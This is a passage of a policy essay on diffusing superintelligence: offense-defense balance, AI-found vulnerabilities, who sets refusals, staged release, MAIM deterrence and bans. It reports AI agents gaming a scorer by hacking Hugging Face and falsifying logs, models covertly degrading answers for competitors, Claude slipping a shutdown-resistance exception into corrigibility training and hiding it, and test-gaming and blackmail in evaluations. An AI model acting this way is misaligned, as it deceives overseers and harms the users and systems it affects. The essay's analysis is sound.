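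Outside critics are harsher. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 repairs among 37,966 findings, or about 0.6 percent. This count is lower than the dashboard's because it comes from a public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws. Most of the findings had not yet reached a developer, so the percentage mostly reflects how many were waiting for someone to check them.

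Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Checking false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

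The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that defenders gained much of a lead. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has released too few details for anyone to check. If he is right about the other models, attackers could already have been using them to find many of the same flaws.

Garrity's figures suggest that searchers now find many of the same flaws. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. He thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and repair the flaw first. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued instead that attackers would rarely have found the flaws defenders find, and a later RAND study supported him. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap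 favours defenders, since a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker. But this is true only if the defender repairs the flaw, because an attacker can rediscover one in the backlog as easily as anyone else.

More money may help with the work that a model can't do alone. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, defenders have roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities each new model can find.

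### How much are attackers using AI?

There is less public data on attacks. Garrity tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He sees this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number is mildly reassuring given how slowly flaws are repaired, but attackers don't report the flaws their own AI finds, so the figure doesn't show how many others they are using.

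AI models are getting better at attacking computer systems. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-stage attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated AI attacks within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

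The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case, and the AI agents that carried it out had not been told to attack. METR traces it to a cybersecurity test in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They divided the work, and some ran experiments that risked their own results so that others could learn from them. They also worked out how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. Insurance Journal reports that the company later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

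The incident was partly a failure of alignment, because these agents were not doing what their holder wanted. But a holder with obedient agents could order a similar attack. The case also weakens the argument that having many searchers favours defence, because hundreds of attacking agents pooled their discoveries, as honest searchers are supposed to. The test included an internal OpenAI model that Hugging Face could not have used to check its own systems beforehand, so equal access to public models does not put defenders on equal terms with an attacker inside a leading laboratory.

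### The weakness nobody will describe

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Researchers at both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they say the public faces no immediate threat.

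The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing one program would not remove them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had expected their switch to take several more years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days before the announcement, they and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to switch as soon as possible.

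Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Swire's argument that openness usually helps defenders of software more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and publicity gets programmers to repair them. Armies, by contrast, keep the locations of their land mines secret because they have little to learn from outsiders. A flaw in widely used cryptography resembles both cases. Outsiders can help replace the old methods, but that takes months or years, and an attacker who learned the details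 could use them immediately. It is therefore reasonable to keep the details secret during the switch.

The secret may not last, though. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and everyone else now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Each new holder of a strong enough model shortens the warning time. If, for illustration, every other capable laboratory had a 5 percent chance each month of making the same discovery, the chance that at least one would succeed in the seven months to the end of June 2027 would be 66 percent with three such laboratories and 97 percent with ten.

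If the unreleased models had been available to everyone this autumn, any user who asked the right question might have found the weaknesses years before the switch. This is a serious argument against releasing every new model to the public immediately. But a ban on this kind of research in the United States wouldn't stop foreign laboratories from making the same discovery. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from doing their own.

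Secrecy also leaves a few parties with knowledge that nobody else can check. If the weaknesses are serious enough, the two companies or the US government might be able to read other people's messages, and everyone else has to trust them not to. Switching to the new standards won't protect old messages that someone has already recorded in encrypted form. But the standards are public and anyone can adopt them, so access to the defence can be much wider than access to the models that showed why people need it so soon.

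### Software can be copied, but bodies can't

Slow repair is already the main weakness of computer defence, and it would be a much bigger problem in biology. A developer can send one repair to a billion computers in a day, but the nearest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine, and each person needs a separate dose. Buterin's long-run argument for software also doesn't apply to biology, since nobody can check the immune system for flaws and correct them before birth.

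Better AI may not be enough for defenders to overcome attackers' advantage in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure has to stop the damage without causing more, which is harder than disrupting a single vital process, as a poison does. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI may increase the advantage attackers already have.

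Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their explanation of why defenders eventually win in software is still useful. It requires that defenders can cover every route so thoroughly that most attacks on each one fail. Defenders probably can't do this against missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile. A quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and 100 produce 25, even though the defender has fired ten times as many interceptors. To stop them all, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

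Growing drone swarms may also favour attackers at first and defenders later, as with software flaws, though this is less certain. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might close off the airspace around a city or a ship. The defender would still have to build the drones and keep them near every place likely to be attacked.

Some parts of biological defence behave like software, in that scientists can share a genetic sequence or a vaccine design worldwide in minutes. Early access to strong models should help defenders there too, but factories and clinics would then be the bottleneck, as volunteer maintainers were for open-source software in 2026.

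*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) is sceptical about trying to settle whether attack or defence has the advantage, and recommends working to shift the balance towards defence whatever the answer is. In biology, governments can start with slow physical work, such as improving ventilation and building spare vaccine factories, long before anyone knows what a superintelligent attacker could do.

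## Who decides what widely held systems refuse to do?

Better ventilation and spare vaccine factories would take years to build. Developers could protect people sooner by making AI systems that refuse to help with attacks, and both Altman and Zuckerberg want some limits of this kind. If systems obeyed every order, any one of a million holders could use one to launch an attack. But refusals bring back part of the problem that diffusion was supposed to solve, because whoever decides which orders are dangerous gains power over every holder. A supplier that can make a system refuse to design a virus can also make it refuse to help a competitor, a strike or an opposition party.

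A supplier that can only block what a holder's system does has less power than one that can command it, since it can't turn the system against anyone. Blocking may still be enough for domination, because a holder whose system refuses to resist the supplier's attack has no defence. And a supplier that can add a refusal in an update can usually add other instructions too.

### Does alignment itself make misuse easier?

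Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present a similar dilemma about AGI. They assume an AGI could dominate humanity, and argue that developers therefore risk catastrophe whether or not alignment succeeds. An AGI with goals its designers never intended would have a reason to dominate humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. An AGI that reliably serves some group of people would give that group the same ability, and they think no human deserves that much trust.

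They conclude that the tradeoff varies with the circumstances, and that developers might avoid both catastrophes. Some misaligned systems, such as those with limited goals, might be fairly harmless. Aligned systems also differ in how easily people can misuse them. A statically aligned system shares its controllers' present goals, while a dynamically aligned one follows their goals as they change. If a company built a statically aligned system to cure diseases, and its owners later decided that they would rather rule the country, the system would go on curing diseases. It would do the same if the owners changed their minds for a good reason.

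Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then examine developers' training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of those people with an AI that judges answers against written principles. Either method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to carry them out. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI in 2022 acknowledged that it made "pernicious systems" easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative.

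They agree that this is a weak reason to stop working on alignment, because an AGI that nobody can direct is dangerous too. It is a better reason to prefer some methods to others. They favour research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. Its drawback is that nobody, including a decent government, could redirect a perfectly robust system if its makers had chosen its goals or refusals badly. Corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, has the opposite drawback, because a future tyrant who gained control of the correction process could remove the system's refusals and repurpose it.

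They also recommend testing for misuse by a system's designers as well as its users. Most safeguards are aimed at customers, and the designers can retrain the model.

### One model, two sets of limits

Anthropic already sells the same model with different refusals to different customers. A limited preview of Mythos, which began in April 2026, went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Claude Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. When a Fable user asks about certain restricted topics, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos users, who were at first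 a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and it worked with the US government on the deployment.

The arrangement was still in place in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Both cost the same, so access to Mythos 5.2 depends on Anthropic's permission.

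This is a sensible way to get strong tools to defenders early, but it has drawbacks for everyone else. Anthropic said in June that Fable's safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Suppose that 100 sessions in every million involve someone planning serious harm and the safeguards are triggered in 4 percent of all sessions. They would be triggered in 40,000 sessions per million, and at least 39,900 of those would involve people with no such plan. Getting a weaker answer now and then hardly matters to most customers, but the safeguards are a serious problem for a virologist whose whole job is a restricted topic. A small foreign laboratory may also find it harder to qualify for Mythos than a large American company would.

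Anthropic also showed how a supplier can limit what its models do for customers without their noticing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a policy, deep in the documentation for Fable and Mythos, under which the models would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After a public outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible. Customers who see a refusal can complain or try another company, but those who unknowingly get a worse answer may blame themselves. The policy is especially relevant to diffusion because it applied to people who might build a competing model, and competitors are supposed to keep the supplier in check.

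OpenAI also has different rules for different customers. Since February 2026 it has let security professionals who verify their identity use its models for some work that it restricts for others. The rules for its promised personal AGI are less clear. Altman and Pachocki say that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control, but their plan doesn't list what a personal AGI would refuse to do or explain how a user could appeal a refusal. At Meta, the independent directors approve the company's safety criteria.

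A determined holder of a model's weights can remove any of its safeguards. Open weights therefore let the holder decide what the system refuses to do, and no supplier can veto how the holder uses it.

### A short list of prohibitions in every system

One compromise would be for every developer to build in the same few prohibitions and otherwise let systems serve their holders. Systems might refuse, for example, to help shut down a country's power grid or make pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

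Banknotes provide a small precedent. Many colour photocopiers and image-editing programs refuse to copy them, because manufacturers adopted detection technology promoted by central banks. Hardly anyone finds this oppressive, since the machines copy everything else. But Adobe added the feature to Photoshop without telling customers, who discovered it themselves. Banknotes are also easier to block than dangerous requests, because they carry printed patterns that a machine can recognise, whereas a request for help with a weapon may look just like a request for help with a vaccine.

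The developer is best placed to secretly change the list of things a system refuses to do. If the list is public, outsiders can test whether a system obeys it, but they can't easily show that the system has no additional rules, because they would have to guess what to look for. Sealed systems on the holder's own machine offer some protection, since the holder could decline an update, but they would then miss fixes too.

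An AI that helps with training could alter a rule too. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents to train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception for changes the model found abhorrent, and the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. Claude did not admit adding the exception until Lundqvist pressed it to explain the failure. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may just have copied a familiar phrase. Still, it is a reason to have people, or at least a different company's AI, check the training material.

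A narrow list of refusals would not affect most science. The difficult cases are in fields such as virology, where vaccine designers and weapon designers both need to know how a virus enters a cell. If systems refuse to help either group, the world loses vaccines, but if they help both, an attacker can pose as a vaccine designer. An exemption for approved laboratories would help, but somebody would have to approve the laboratories, as Anthropic does for Mythos.

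Holders would keep most of their independence under this plan, as long as the list forbids particular weapons rather than political aims. A ban on helping to overthrow the government would protect a dictatorship as much as an elected government, whereas a ban on making pandemic pathogens would still let citizens use their systems to organise, communicate privately and protect their computers from either kind of government.

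The prohibitions would be useful even if some holders escaped them. The earlier illustration assumed that a million unrestricted holders would make one devastating attempt a year. If only 1 percent of them had systems without limits, those 10,000 would make about one attempt a century. But people who remove safeguards are probably more dangerous than average. If they were 100 times as likely to attack, there would again be about one attempt a year.

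### Do the values that developers teach hold up?

A shared list also requires training that works in situations developers didn't foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested such training on older Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, the AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one, it learned that an employee who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

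| What the extra training showed | Amount of text | Share of tests with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

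Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour achieved surprisingly little until the examples included good reasons. Examples of an AI advising people who faced a dilemma worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the test, where the AI faced the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

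A model trained on dilemmas like those in a test can do well on the test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. An inspector who used only that test would have approved it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If that holds for newer models, a holder who gives a system a new name and role might unintentionally weaken its values.

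These tests measure whether an AI does something terrible on its own initiative. Refusing a determined holder may be harder, because the holder can keep trying. If each attempt to get around a refusal has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. Suppliers can watch for repeated attempts and close the account, but not if the holder is running a private copy.

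The evidence from Anthropic in December was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work on what happens inside models, which is becoming more necessary because researchers can learn less from the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

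Results are better for problems that developers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception and letting users trick the model into breaking its rules. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Developers could write similar tests for a short list of prohibitions, so they may be able to enforce the items on it fairly well, though not necessarily against attacks that nobody had thought to put in a test.

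In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that aligning superintelligence is unsolved. Present methods make refusals a useful layer of defence, but a plan to give everyone superintelligence would need those methods to work much more reliably, on systems that nobody has built.

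### Rules that no single party can change

Governments could set the list of what systems refuse to do, by law or through a public process, instead of leaving it to developers. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Participants influenced the content, but Anthropic still trained the model and could have changed the principles afterwards. A law could be enforced through courts and penalties, and could give people a right of appeal.

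To prevent secret changes, a law could require several independent bodies to approve each new version of the rules, and systems could be designed to reject any update without their digital signatures. Suppose there are seven bodies and five must agree. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are is about one in 5,700, compared with one in ten for a single body. However, requiring five approvals would slow repairs. If each body also has an independent 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to approve an urgent fix, there is a 2.6 percent chance that fewer than five would approve it.

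The bodies would have to be independent, which is unlikely if one government can put pressure on all seven. Bodies in rival countries would be harder to control together. Those countries could probably agree to forbid pandemic weapons, which threaten all of them, but would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as unlawful rebellion. Signatures also can't show that the training worked, and they don't stop someone who has the weights and can remove the check.

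Public laws can have secret interpretations. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that a secret American court had interpreted a published law as allowing the government to collect the phone records of millions of people. A secret order to an AI supplier could similarly change what its systems refuse to do without changing the published rules.

For research that can do both good and harm, controlling access by law has some advantages over leaving it to a company's application process. American laboratories already must register with the government before working with the most dangerous pathogens, and their staff undergo security checks. A similar licence for unrestricted AI could have published criteria and a right of appeal. But legislatures are slow, and a list of forbidden techniques might be out of date within months.

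A law could also protect holders from their supplier, for example by forbidding the supplier to cut off a newspaper for political reasons. It would protect them much less from the state, because a system that always obeys the law will also obey bad laws. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Americans who helped people escape from slavery committed a crime, so a perfectly law-abiding AI would have refused to help them. Courts and constitutions can limit this danger while they remain independent, but an aspiring dictator would try to capture them early.

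### One filter for everyone

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further and proposes that all powerful AI pass through a central authority, which would remove dangerous uses before anyone else received it. People could still use superhuman AI medical researchers to develop drugs, for example, but the authority would monitor these systems or build in controls to stop them from helping with biological weapons. It would also restrict some work in robotics, engineering, materials science and AI research itself.

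This is the most flexible of the three approaches for legitimate researchers. The authority could consider who was asking, watch the work and notice when someone split a weapons project into harmless-looking pieces. But it could also see what every laboratory in the world was working on and favour its friends.

Secret changes would be easiest here, because one organisation would control every system's limits. Outside auditors could inspect the rules, compare them with the running software and send test requests that the authority couldn't distinguish from real ones. They would also need access to the training, since experience with Sonnet 4.5 shows that a system can do well on a familiar test and badly elsewhere. The auditors would probably need their own strong AI to interpret what they found, and if the authority had set that AI's limits too, it could restrict what the AI noticed.

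Holders would be almost unable to resist the authority. The essay accepts this and argues that the authority must have a strategic advantage over everyone else, since otherwise somebody could build an unfiltered system. A critic's reply argues that comfort without power would not last, because people with more money always try to turn it into power over others. Audits answer this criticism only if someone can act on a bad report. A court or parliament could do so as long as the authority still obeyed it. A rival state could do so if it had comparable systems outside the filter, but the plan is meant to prevent such a rival.

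## Would staged release, a few holders or a ban work better?

A central filter would need an authority that nobody could resist. Other plans would limit the danger from widely held superintelligence without one. Developers could hold back each new capability until defences against it are ready. A few governments could keep the most dangerous systems to themselves. Or countries could agree not to build superintelligence, permanently or until the world is better prepared. Each plan has to be enforceable, stop catastrophic attacks, and keep any one party from dominating the rest.

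### Preparing before a capability spreads

The leading companies usually have a new capability months before anyone can download a model that matches it. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged society to adapt, because controlling who gets AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

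Toner distinguishes the most advanced AI from AI with some fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the most advanced model costs more every year, so governments can keep track of the few organisations that can afford it. Reproducing a fixed ability costs less every year, so governments would have to track more and more people. Similarly, if a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore opposes trying to permanently stop dangerous AI from spreading, but supports short delays that give people time to prepare.

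Toner suggests preparing by helping power and water companies rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Few of these measures depend on having the best AI. Buterin's d/acc programme would speed up the same kind of work, so the two ideas can be combined by forecasting the danger, building the defence and then letting the capability spread.

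Earlier forecasts or later release can lengthen a buffer. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, anyone can download an equivalent model nine months later, and the defences take two years to install after the discovery. People would be exposed for 15 months. If tests had predicted the ability six months earlier and developers had delayed open release by six months, people would be exposed for only three months.

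### How long does a buffer last?

Once a capability exists, it quickly becomes cheap to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. A fall by a factor of *R* takes ln *R* / ln 13 years, or about 11 months for every factor of ten. If a dangerous project costs $10 million to run when it first becomes possible, and an attacker has $10,000, the price alone prevents the attacker from running it for about 32 months.

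Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls faster than that average at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold drop takes about six months at the first rate and 18 months at the second, so prices fall fastest when defenders have had the least time to prepare. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year, which would leave the $1,000 task at $100 to $200 after one year. Both estimates come from benchmarks. A real attack also involves retries, checking and often physical materials, whose costs may fall much more slowly.

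Epoch AI's figure also measures the cost of using a model, not of training one. Somebody who rents a cheap model still has to get past the supplier's refusals and can lose access at any time. For an attacker who needs an unrestricted system, the buffer lasts until somebody trains an equivalent and publishes its weights, or until a thief steals a model's weights. Running costs then determine how many people can use the copy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A city would probably need longer than that to put air filters and sensors in all its buildings.

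Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appears every six months and each takes two years to prepare for, governments will have four programmes running at once. Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if AI advances this fast. A new technique could also greatly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, leaving no buffer.

### Who would hold the models in the meantime?

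Staged release stops attacks only if the defences are ready when the buffer before general release ends. Developers could release each capability when defences reach an agreed standard instead of on a fixed date. But a company that waits can't make its competitors wait, and the buffer ends as soon as one of them releases the capability. Buffers exist today mainly because companies choose to keep their newest models closed. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules for them.

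The plan is weaker against domination, because delaying release also leaves everyone outside the company further behind. Two years might be about right for installing sensors, but it would be far too long if the company could use its superintelligence to disarm everyone else in three months. Toner doesn't claim to solve this problem, since the argument for buffers concerns misuse by outsiders and doesn't cover AI takeover.

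Developers could reduce the risk by giving many independent parties early access, as they did for cyber defenders in 2026. If those parties included courts, universities and foreign governments, more people could check the leader during the buffer, but each party would also be another place the model might leak from.

### Deterring a monopoly by sabotage

A second group of plans would leave superintelligence with a few states. The best known is *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states stay competitive in AI, deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists and rogue states, and prevent each other from gaining a monopoly. Under the last part, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first secretly spoil a training run, then attack the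 data centres if that fails. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt.

At first, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work more like a ban than like sharing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope that it would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states could set up inspections. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

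It's hard to say when a recursion has begun, because AI is taking over research gradually. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the lack of a clear threshold would leave each side watching the other with near paranoia. He also thinks the threat isn't credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

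States would also have to know what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost relatively little to train. A state could also mistake a rival's ordinary computing for a bid for superintelligence, which could start a war. Suppose each state has a 2 percent chance per year of making that mistake about any given rival. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 4 percent a year with two states and 33 percent with five, because five states each watching the other four make 20 such judgments. This kind of deterrence would therefore suit a world with very few holders.

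Sabotage may also not be much of a punishment. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics at the research organisation RAND objected that a state loses its project whether it gives up voluntarily or its rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and sabotage would leave it only 10 worse off than giving up. By the formula for the attacker's dilemma, the state would be deterred only if its chance of being stopped exceeded 91 percent. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* similarly argues that an enormous prize would tempt states into reckless risks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that presses on, because protecting the project takes money away from research and refusing to negotiate reveals hostile intentions.

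Mazarr proposes instead that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and protects its data centres and makes its society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

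Which advice is better depends on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a war. Wildeford also criticised the plan, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he doubts either country could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart, and reply that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. The faster progress that METR found in 2026 makes a slow transition less certain, but it is far from evidence of a sudden jump. If one came, well-protected data centres would mostly benefit whoever was seeking a monopoly.

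### Keeping dangerous AI from everyone else

Hendrycks and colleagues would keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and training systems to refuse harmful requests. Rival governments share an interest in this, since a pathogen released by a cult would threaten them all. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether their governments could cooperate against such misuse while still competing.

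Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The paper notes that the effort was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest models, but much less of one for running a model that has already leaked, and falling costs make control harder every year. So a small group of holders could probably keep the newest capabilities from terrorists for a while, but keeping older ones from them would get harder over time.

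### Would joint American and Chinese control be tolerable?

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes this reasoning further, arguing that neither defence nor deterrence would work with many holders. It predicts that the United States and China will nationalise their leading laboratories, and perhaps take over the whole AI supply chain, so that future systems serve the two countries' joint goals. They would have to do this early, because training costs fall over time and later enforcement would be more invasive and less effective.

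A catastrophic weapon with no defence would be a good reason not to give everyone superintelligence, but a weaker reason for letting two governments have it. A ban that both governments enforced would also keep the weapon from terrorists, without giving either government power over everyone else. The essay mostly compares joint control with wide diffusion, so it doesn't establish that joint control is necessary. It even says that systems guaranteeing everyone's welfare and political rights from the start would be preferable. It's also unclear whether joint control would last. Seth Herd thought even a handful of governments with superintelligence might not coexist indefinitely.

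Other countries have good reason to object. Forethought, a research organisation, considers what middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could do if the United States came to produce, say, 99 percent of the world's output. It suggests that they use their importance to the chip industry now, promising chips and equipment in return for access to the best AI and threatening to supply China if the United States refuses. Later they might demand the ability to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

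Forethought also proposes a backup, in which the superintelligence would refuse to crush other countries. This would protect them only if the American government were unable to retrain the system, replace it or bomb the computers it runs on. That would mean permanently handing military power to an AI, and foreigners would have to verify far more than the training, which Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war". Middle powers would therefore do better to keep some power of their own, and they have to start early, because they will have little to bargain with once someone else has superintelligence.

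Citizens of the two ruling countries wouldn't necessarily be safer. The two governments would deter each other from attacking, but they could easily agree to ignore how each treated its own people. The essay's critic says the most important variable is the "Gini coefficient of power", meaning how unequally power is distributed. Forethought agrees that having more independent countries would avoid a single point of failure if American democracy collapsed. It also concedes that more powers make wars and reckless races more likely and bioweapons harder to stop.

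### The case for not building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that nobody should build superintelligence on the present path. He objects to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, each at or above the level of the best humans. He would accept a system with only one or two of these, such as an AI that designs proteins better than any chemist but does nothing else. Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, including medicines and faster science, without a machine that can replace people altogether.

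Much of Aguirre's case is that humans couldn't control a superintelligence, which doesn't apply if alignment works. But he argues that many of the dangers would remain. A few giant companies could absorb most of the economy, weapons of mass destruction would become easier to make, and states might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Aguirre would have governments take four steps:

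1. Measure and report the computing power used to train and run AI.
2. Put hard limits on both, partly through security features built into the chips.
3. Make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.
4. Demand stronger guarantees of safety as systems become more capable.

The limit on running AI matters as much as the limit on training. Without it, a company could run a million copies of a permitted model and get some of the power of a forbidden one.

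### Would rival states agree to stop?

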